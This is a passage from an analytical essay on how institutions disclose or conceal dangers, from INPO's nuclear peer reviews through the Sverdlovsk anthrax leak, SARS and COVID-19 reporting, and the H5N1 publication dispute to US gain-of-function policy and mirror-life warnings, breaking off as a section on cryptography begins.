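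The public sees little of this because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plants will be frank. Aviation's confidential reporting system relies on a similar bargain. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a citizens' group, partly because companies might otherwise stop providing them. The people who run reactors therefore share safety information freely, but people who live nearby have to trust that someone is using it.

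American plants improved after 1979, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The commentator Jack Devanney credits it with bringing the worst plants closer to the best and with shortening refueling shutdowns. He also points out that much of the rise in plants' output in the 1980s came from demand catching up with an industry that had overbuilt. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (NEI, 2020) reports improving trends in worker safety and accident risk, but NEI is the industry's trade association and has a stake in the answer.

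The NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures after Three Mile Island, and operators gained years of experience. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which can shut a plant down, so Devanney's evidence doesn't support his view that the NRC could disappear tomorrow without any harm to the way the plants run. Fear of the NRC may be one reason managers listen to their peers.

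INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The industry had known for years that such leaks could corrode steel, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant repeatedly while the hole was growing.

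## Admitting outbreaks and laboratory leaks: open and closed states

Disease outbreaks are common enough to compare across many countries, so they can help show whether closed states are generally worse than open ones at admitting danger. Nuclear accidents are too rare for this. A few outbreaks began in laboratories that governments had reasons to protect.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. The disease mainly affects grazing animals, but the spores of the bacterium that causes it can kill people who inhale them. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the news reached the Western press in 1980, American intelligence agencies reviewed their satellite images and signal intercepts from spring 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination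 trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson spent years asking to investigate the outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States, described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed all the deaths to eating bad meat. Meselson and several colleagues thought this was plausible but wanted more evidence. They did not reach Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from a government list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families.

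In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the source to Compound 19. They worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations fell in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of Monday, April 2, and very rarely during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to the compound, and the classes began that Monday. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

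Local health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But their posters warned about uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at checkpoints. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter and that the mistake was discovered shortly afterward. If so, the army could have warned doctors almost at once. Among the victims who died, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and at least 41 of the 66 deaths came after April 11, when doctors confirmed anthrax. Giving antibiotics to everyone downwind in the first week would probably have saved many of them.

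Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. In May 1992, as Russia's president, he reportedly said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Meselson's team could show where the spores came from, but not what people at the compound had been doing with them.

### Two weapons programs

President Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969, partly on Meselson's advice, and kept only defensive research. The United States and the Soviet Union then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. After signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its program, much of it through Biopreparat, an organization that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. An honest account of Sverdlovsk would therefore have exposed a treaty violation as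 well as an accident, which helps explain why officials blamed meat for so long.

The American decision didn't persuade the Soviets to stop. Alibekov later said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The Soviets didn't believe the public announcement because they couldn't check it. This fits Bohr's view that countries need to see what their rivals are doing, although Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway.

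### SARS and the rules that followed

The first known patients with SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, fell ill in southern China in November 2002. That month a Canadian system that scans news reports for signs of disease alerted the World Health Organization (WHO) to a possible influenza outbreak there. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information, but the government dismissed the request. It confirmed an outbreak only in February 2003, after the Hong Kong press had reported one and the WHO had asked again. It insisted that everything was under control.

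*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) explains that during the 2003 SARS epidemic, the WHO could not warn other countries about an outbreak without the affected government's consent. In late February an infected doctor traveled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, where he infected international travelers. The WHO issued its first global alert on March 12. SARS eventually reached 29 countries and killed about 900 people. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted, and the country's leaders dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

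A year later China did admit a laboratory leak. In the spring of 2004 SARS escaped from a national virology institute in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. The health ministry announced the outbreak, and the government later punished officials at the institute. Closed states do sometimes admit accidents, though in this case patients had already appeared in two parts of the country and the WHO was watching closely.

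In 2005 the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, their agreement on reporting outbreaks. The old version covered only a short list of diseases. Under the new one, which took effect in 2007, governments have 48 hours to assess any event that might become an international emergency, and another 24 hours to report it. The WHO may use unofficial sources and, if a government won't cooperate, warn other countries without its consent.

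Ge argues that this reform changed the reasoning of governments that expected to be punished for honesty. A country that reports an outbreak risks having others close their borders to it, and a politically isolated country can expect more closures and less help. Once the WHO can announce the outbreak anyway, a government gains little by hiding it. After the reform, reports increased from countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not from countries distant from China or Russia. But Ge counted outbreak notices on the WHO's website, so part of the increase might come from the WHO using its new freedom to publish.

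### The first weeks of COVID-19

The new rules faced a harder test in December 2019, when the first known patients fell ill with pneumonia in Wuhan. The WHO learned of the cluster on December 31 from a notice by the city's health commission, and Chinese officials answered its questions on January 3. Other countries therefore heard within weeks of the first known cases, compared with about three months for SARS.

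China's early disclosures about COVID-19 in 2020 were incomplete. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, and the government did not confirm until January 20 that it was spreading between people. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but the national health commission had told them not to publish without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released a sequence on January 11, and the authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The sequence greatly helped efforts to defend against the virus. Researchers abroad started designing tests and vaccines from it within days, and they could have had it at least a week sooner.

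The WHO had the legal power to contradict China in public, but it needed China's permission to send experts. Ge's model accounts for the risk that a government the WHO overrules can obstruct its later investigations. The revised regulations seem to have sped up the first notice without ensuring that the details were true. In September, the WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reported that governments were still negotiating a related problem, the terms on which they share samples of dangerous pathogens.

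### Where COVID-19 came from

A joint study by Chinese scientists and experts convened by the WHO concluded in 2021 that a laboratory origin for COVID-19 was "extremely unlikely". According to Fortune (2021), the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the assessment had not been extensive enough, and the United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries criticized the findings.

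The WHO then appointed 27 outside experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), who published their latest report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, in June 2025. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of the original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that without more data nobody can be certain when, where or how the virus reached people. The group could not rule out a laboratory-related accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Not all members agreed, and Global News reported that one resigned and three others asked for their names to be taken off the report.

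The case for an animal origin rests largely on Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients worked at the market or lived near it, and swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors may have missed early patients elsewhere because they were looking for a link to the market. People who suspect a laboratory accident point out that the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and experimented on related bat viruses, and that the bats carrying the closest known relatives live far from the city. But no public evidence shows that the institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

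The missing information bears on both explanations. WHO (2025) listed three things it had asked China for and not received:

- **Hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients.** These could help show whether the virus was already spreading before it reached the market.
- **More detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets.** Investigators could use it to trace the animals to farms and look for related infections there.
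- **Information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories.** This could reveal whether anyone had been handling a similar virus, or had fallen ill.

China's government says that it has cooperated and that investigators should now look in other countries. Its refusal to share these records is not good evidence for either explanation, because both would embarrass officials, who would have failed to control either the wild animal trade after SARS or a laboratory. Open states have withheld evidence too. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it favored a laboratory origin, a judgment it held with low confidence, but did not publish the intelligence behind it.

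Full disclosure might still not settle the question, since officials closed and cleaned the market before anyone had properly sampled its live animals. Meselson's team could reconstruct the Sverdlovsk release 13 years later because families remembered where the victims had been and the airport had kept weather records. That method would not work for a virus that spreads from person to person.

### Comparing many countries

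Judging whether China's behavior is typical of closed states requires comparing many outbreaks. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) examined 318 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Countries with freer presses and more internet users had shorter delays between the first record of an outbreak and the first public report. The expected delay was more than a month in a country with no internet users, compared with one day in a country where 75 people in 100 were online.

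Internet use was rising almost everywhere in those years and disease surveillance was improving, but the analysis did not adjust for the year. Some of the apparent effect of the internet is probably due to other changes over the same period. The study's estimate that China's delay fell from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 in 2009 has the same weakness. The study predicted both figures from the country's press freedom, internet use and similar data, rather than measuring how fast its officials reported.

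Official reports from free countries can be slow too. Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, matched 322 WHO reports with reports of the same events on ProMED-mail, an independent service that also uses news stories and tips. ProMED's reports came about four days earlier on average. The odds of a gap longer than three days were about ten times as high for free countries as for unfree ones, though the data were consistent with anything from about twice to 65 times. The likely reason is that journalists in free countries don't wait for the health ministry, while in unfree countries the gap may be short because nobody publishes anything until the government does.

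During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could check the deaths governments reported against *excess deaths*, the number of deaths in a period beyond what was expected from earlier years. A country with many more excess deaths than official COVID-19 deaths may be undercounting, though some of the difference will be people who died because hospitals were full or because they avoided going to one.

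*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) compared the two figures month by month. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compared totals across more countries, using estimates from The Economist. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) looked only at excess deaths in 2020, before most people could get a vaccine.

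| Study | Countries | Undercounting of deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumayer and Plümper | 93, March 2020 to December 2021 | 12.7 more per 100,000 people each month in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic | Weak evidence of fewer in democracies |
| Knutsen and Kolvani | Up to 175, to September 2021 | 152 per 100,000 in autocracies, 51 in democracies | No clear difference overall |
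| Martín-Martín and colleagues | 80, in 2020 | Not studied | Fewer in democracies |

The evidence that democracies report deaths more honestly than autocracies is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent more of them. In Knutsen and Kolvani's data, democracies officially reported about 116 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people and autocracies only 39. Including uncounted deaths raises the figures to roughly 167 and 191, so autocracies no longer appear to have done better. Neumayer and Plümper caution that a gap between reported and actual deaths does not prove that any particular government lied, but they make an exception for Belarus, which never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day before August 18, 2021.

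It is harder to tell whether democracy itself saved lives, because democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways. They tend to be richer and have more competent administrations, which helps, but they also tend to have older populations, which raises the number of deaths. In Knutsen and Kolvani's analysis, going from the least to the most impartial administration was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, while democracy had no clear effect by itself. Among countries with capable governments, however, democracies did have fewer deaths than autocracies.

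Many poor countries don't register deaths reliably, so researchers must leave those countries out or estimate their figures. The Economist's estimates come from a statistical model whose 121 inputs include measures of democracy, so using them to study democracy is slightly circular. Martín-Martín and colleagues used a democracy index that includes how well a government functions, and only 10 of their 80 countries were authoritarian. All three studies end before December 2022, when China lifted its restrictions and the virus spread through most of its population.

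*Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021) studies epidemics from 1900 to 2019, leaving out COVID-19. Its model predicts about 70% fewer deaths in the most democratic countries than in the most authoritarian ones, other things equal. If autocracies hid deaths in earlier epidemics too, the true gap may be larger, but differences between countries that the model doesn't capture could also account for some of the gap.

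McMann and Tisch credit free elections and the power of legislatures and courts to restrain leaders. They expected freedom of expression to contribute little on balance, because people can use it to organize against health measures as well as to criticize officials. *Regime type and data manipulation* similarly found that the best predictors of deliberate undercounting were a lack of independent opposition parties and a lack of fair elections. Published information may therefore do the most good where someone can remove the officials it embarrasses.

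### The anthrax letters and Pirbright

Elections and a free press did not prevent serious failures in American and British laboratories. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the army's biological defense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

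If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he needed nothing from the open literature. He already had the spores, equipment and training because his job was to defend against anthrax. The investigation took almost seven years. For much of that time, the FBI pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars in a settlement. Meanwhile, Ivins was helping the FBI analyze the evidence.

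The American system allowed outsiders to challenge the result. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences committee, which the FBI had asked to review its science, reported that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, but the case against him never went to trial.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The farm was a few kilometers from Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and the vaccine company Merial worked with the virus. Within about a day, officials announced that the strain matched one used at the site and was not known to be circulating in animals. Two investigations reported in early September that live virus had probably leaked from old, damaged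 drains, and that construction trucks had then carried contaminated mud onto the roads.

The British government named the likely source far sooner than the Soviet government did after Sverdlovsk, but it had much less to lose, because the virus hardly ever infects people and the work was legal and publicly known. For several years before the leak, the institute, the company and the agriculture ministry had discussed replacing the drains without settling who would pay. The ministry had a conflict of interest because it both licensed the site and was one of the institute's main customers. This was much like the conflict in the Soviet nuclear industry, where the safety inspectors had belonged to the ministry that designed the reactors. After an independent review, the government moved inspection of such laboratories to its workplace safety agency.

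## Reviewing experiments before they are funded or published: virology

After Pirbright, a separate agency checked whether British laboratories were containing their viruses. Whether anyone should do a particular experiment is a different question, and reviewers can say no at two main points, before the experiment is funded and before its results are published.

An experiment can be reviewed before funding, when a government agency or foundation decides whether to pay for it. A refusal at this point reduces the risk of both accidents and misuse, because the dangerous virus may never be made. But reviewers have to guess what the experiment will produce, and scientists with other funding can go ahead anyway. An experiment can also be reviewed before publication, when researchers, journal editors and sometimes government advisers decide what others may read. They know the result by then, but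 the virus already exists. Withholding the paper can make misuse harder, but it doesn't stop the virus from escaping from the lab.

Reviewing experiments only before they are funded would miss unexpected dangers. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Other scientists worried that someone could do the same with smallpox. A funder would have had little reason to refuse the project, because nobody expected the danger.

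### Asilomar

Biologists once tried to settle such questions themselves, in public. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 150 people, including journalists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated danger and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

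The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. Nearly 50 years later, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the rules with a policy covering all biological hazards.

Berg and the other organizers had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. This probably made agreement easier, since everyone there wanted to avoid an accident. But the precautions would not have stopped someone who wanted to cause harm. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons program.

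### The H5N1 papers

Deliberate misuse was the main worry in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The experiments were *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed kind may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

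Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to Science. Kawaoka sent his to Nature. American officials then asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that the government had set up after the anthrax letters. On December 20 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work.

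The board had no power to stop the papers. The journals' editors took its advice seriously, but they wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. In 1940 Breit's committee had planned to do this for a small number of physicists. The H5N1 details would have had to reach virologists and health officials in many countries, and American officials could not find a practical and lawful way to choose the recipients and prevent them from sharing the details.

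In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while people discussed the risks. The pause ended up lasting a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting of 22 people, many of them flu researchers, favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The advisory board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts the meeting through one member, the virologist Michael Imperiale. Officials handed out the drafts there because a foreign government considered one of them too risky to mail or email. Partial publication was no longer an option, so the members had to choose between full publication and none. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

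Since December, Fouchier had revised his paper to make clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also heard more about how the results might help health officials recognize dangerous viruses in nature, which Imperiale found compelling. But those who argued for publication included Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research. Michael Osterholm, another board member, complained afterward that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. Even if he was wrong about their motives, a funder had an interest in showing that its research was useful.

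Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. The Netherlands treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export under its *export control* law, which requires a license to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Fouchier objected that basic science was exempt, but he applied for a license and received it on April 27. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and Science published Fouchier's on June 22.

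Fouchier's employer went to court to establish that scientists did not need a license to publish. A Dutch court ruled against it in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The government's license requirement was the only legal power in the affair that could have blocked a paper, and the courts never settled whether the government was entitled to use it.

By the time the board reviewed the papers, one of the most valuable pieces of enabling knowledge was already public. People had known since the Malta conference that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals, much as every government knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

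### Did the results help?

Supporters say the research improved surveillance and vaccine planning. The papers identified changes in the virus that people monitoring bird flu could look for. Kawaoka told Undark that his work also showed that countries should maintain stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

These benefits required different amounts of openness. A health minister deciding whether to buy vaccine needs to know that the virus could become more dangerous, and the shortened papers would have included that. Laboratories that monitor the virus need to know which changes to look for. Vaccine stockpiling therefore helps justify doing the experiments, but only surveillance does much to justify publishing the details.

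Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that such details were reliable. Virologists had once put a mutation into a common flu strain, and it had crippled the virus. As that strain evolved in nature, the same mutation became an advantage, and a drug-resistant virus carrying it spread around the world. A change that is dangerous in one strain may therefore be harmless in another, and flu evolves so quickly that laboratory findings may be out of date by the time a journal publishes them.

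For GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), Congress's auditors looked for evidence of benefits from gain-of-function research by reviewing recent publications and interviewing eight experts. Seven of the eight said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven considered the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. They were chosen for their range of views and are too few to show what most experts think, but their reasons are informative.

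Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a benefit. Critics pointed out that the bird flu and bat coronavirus experiments had not led directly to any approved medical product. Defenders replied that such findings add to the knowledge that vaccine developers draw on later. That is a normal standard for basic science, but almost any experiment can meet it, so it seems too weak for one that could start a pandemic.

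The spread of H5N1 among American dairy cattle has since provided a partial test. Between the start of 2024 and December 2025, 41 human cases linked to dairy herds were confirmed. Researchers are checking the virus for changes that might help it spread between people. The 2012 papers give them some idea of where to look, but nobody has shown how much sooner this would help them notice a dangerous strain.

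There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers to cause harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have the skills and equipment to repeat the work, and somebody could still do so.

Lipsitch also worried about laboratory accidents, which can happen whether or not results are published. In 2014 he and a colleague estimated from American records that a high-security laboratory would have about two infections among its workers for every 1,000 years of operation. At that rate, ten laboratories operating for ten years would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of at least one infection. Most infections would probably not start an epidemic, and some virologists said that he had misread the records and overstated the danger. But even a much lower risk would be a reason to review such experiments before they begin.

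### Publishing without a journal

The publication check has weakened since 2012, because biologists no longer need a journal to reach a large audience. In 2013 a nonprofit laboratory in New York opened bioRxiv, a website where biologists post *preprints*, papers that a journal has not yet reviewed. Its staff screen submissions for obvious dangers, but they have much less time than the advisory board had in 2012, and an author they turn away can post the paper elsewhere.

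As part of open science, many researchers now release their data, computer code and step-by-step laboratory methods along with their papers so that others can check and reuse the work. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink argued in *Biosecurity in an Age of Open Science* (2022) that this could make misuse easier in a small part of biology, such as the engineering of viruses. They suggested keeping the riskiest material in databases that only approved researchers can use.

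They also saw an opportunity in *preregistration*, in which scientists record their plans before starting a study. Open-science advocates promote it because it makes disappointing results harder to hide. Someone could also use the recorded plans to assess the danger before the experiment begins.

A single rule on openness for all of biology would be too blunt. Zhang Yongzhen's release of the COVID-19 virus's genome helped defenders and gave attackers little, since the virus was already spreading. A method for making a virus more contagious, however, could help an attacker long before anyone has a defense.

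### Funding reviews from 2014 to 2024

After a series of laboratory failures in the summer of 2014, the American government moved toward stopping experiments before they were funded. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, and the agency shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. Vials of smallpox turned up in an unsecured storeroom at NIH. These accidents made it harder to argue that the best laboratories were safe enough, although none of them came from a gain-of-function experiment.

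In July, Lipsitch and about 20 others called for a careful comparison of risks and benefits before such experiments went further. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one expressing confidence in existing safety standards. In October, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

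The pause also affected work that was not especially dangerous. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that all his laboratory research on seasonal flu had stopped, although he had not proposed to make a new virus.

In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Funding agencies referred a proposal to an HHS committee if they expected the project to make or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The committee weighed the risks and benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. It then advised the funding agency, which made the final decision.

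The committee reviewed only four projects before the system ended. ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the process, gives the results on its *Research Reviews* page.

| Year referred | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Funded, with changes |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu in mammals | Funded, with changes |
| 2019 | A larger influenza research program | Funded without the enhanced-pathogen work |
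| 2024 | Not disclosed | Not funded |

The numbers are small partly because the funding agency decided which proposals the committee would see. An agency had to refer work that it "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen. An earlier audit, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, criticized this test, which officials could interpret differently. NIH was supporting 200 to 300 projects a year involving pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most would not have met the test, so the figure doesn't prove that NIH missed any that did, but outsiders could not check.

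Outsiders could see little of the reasoning either. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, from U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the research, reported that only the government's biosecurity advisers and a few members of Congress knew who sat on the committee. ASPR briefly explains the approvals but does not publish proposals that the government refused to fund. Anonymity may have protected reviewers from harassment, which many virologists have experienced since 2020, but it also prevented outsiders from finding conflicts of interest.

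An anonymous applicant described the process to Undark. In February 2022 the applicant's team asked NIH for money to study naturally occurring mutations of the COVID-19 virus, using a weakened version of the virus. NIH decided that the proposal needed the HHS review. The team had no template for the documents the committee wanted, and spent hundreds of hours preparing them. In July 2024 the committee rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed, some of it in the review itself, that the results might no longer be useful.

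GAO found in January 2026 that HHS already gave other federal officials some of the information it kept from the public, such as the risks reviewers had found in certain projects and the precautions they had required. Some officials told GAO they would support publishing totals, including how many proposals they had refused because of the risk. Those totals would be safety information of little use to an attacker. The Food and Drug Administration said it did not publish because nothing required it to.

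Local oversight has made more progress toward openness. Since June 2025, NIH has required research institutions to post their biosafety committees' minutes online. Institutions must also report serious accidents to NIH, which may release the reports in full.

### What is in force in late 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that would have required special review of more experiments, starting a year later. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects.

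On May 5, 2025, just before the policy was to start, President Trump ordered a replacement for it within 120 days. He also ordered agencies to end funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspend it elsewhere. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy that followed, the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for pandemic prevention because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

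The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The policy prohibited federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of any of seven results, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen spread more easily and re-creating an extinct one. The 2017 review had allowed such work when its benefits justified the risk.

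Projects that only *might* produce one of these results must go through several steps:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project might qualify, and a committee at the scientist's institution helps assess it.
2. The funding agency checks the declaration and sends the proposal to a new independent review body.
3. The body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency then decides whether to pay.

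The new body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists declared no danger. This addresses a weakness of the 2017 system, in which nobody outside the funding agency checked the projects it did not refer. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, although it may leave out sensitive information.

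The policy makes it hard to tell a banned project from one that only needs review. A project needs review if it has the "potential" for a dangerous result, meaning that experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it is banned if it poses a "substantial risk" of one. The policy gives no number for either. Lipsitch said that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

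In late 2026 the policy is official, but the 2025 suspension is still the main restriction in practice. It continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the body, but it gives two different deadlines for the guidance, mid-November and mid-January 2027. After the policy came out, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the suspended projects as paused, and ASPR had not posted any reviews by the new body or said who would serve on it.

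The ban has large gaps. It does not cover privately funded research, though institutions that take federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind to the government each year. The government will treat this information as confidential where appropriate. Research done only on computers is also mostly exempt. For publication, the policy only advises editors to "consider" stricter review of risky papers, so American journals have about as much freedom to publish as they had in 2012.

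### The warning about mirror life

The policy also bans funding for *mirror bacteria*, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* on December 12, 2024, that such a bacterium might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

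The scientists who issued the warning also published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try to make one or fund the work unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own work toward a mirror cell, which made the warning more persuasive.

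The American funding ban followed 19 months later. The warning very probably contributed to it, though the policy includes mirror organisms without explanation. Nobody yet had a product, a company or a career that depended on a finished mirror bacterium, so stopping was much easier than it would have been later. Still, 虎嗅网 reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage.

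A public warning can also draw dangerous people's attention to a weapon. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had learned of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. The report on mirror life explains why the organism might be so destructive, and someone choosing a weapon would want that information.

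The authors could have approached the few relevant laboratories privately, as Szilard did in 1939, but private warnings reach only the people whom someone thinks to warn. A chemist who started work on mirror cells in 2030 might not see the danger, just as the Berkeley physicists did not see the danger in their 1940 letter. The general idea was also already public, since Wired had run an article in 2010 about the possible dangers of mirror cells.

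Publishing therefore seems to have been the better choice in this case. Funders who read the report can immediately refuse to pay for the creation of a mirror bacterium, which a terrorist still can't make even with the report's help. The same warning would be much more dangerous if anyone with an ordinary laboratory could make the organism it described.

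## Restricting the spread of a technique: cryptography

From the 1970s to 2000, the American government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. People outside the government had already invented the technique.

Until the 1970s, both sides of a secret conversation needed the same key, and somebody had to deliver it beforehand, often by courier. That is workable for an army but not for two strangers who want to do business over a network. *Public-key encryption* avoids this by giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key unscrambles it. In the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. A computer can multiply the primes quickly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer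 to recover them from the product. The owner of a private key can also use it to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Encryption protects everyone who uses it, including spies and criminals. That made it a threat to the work of the National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, which depended on reading foreign governments' messages, and to police, who relied on wiretaps. In terms of the offense-defense balance, these agencies were the attackers, and publishing a good code helped the people they wanted to listen to. Publishing a new way to break codes helps attackers, at least until designers learn to resist it.

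### What GCHQ kept to itself

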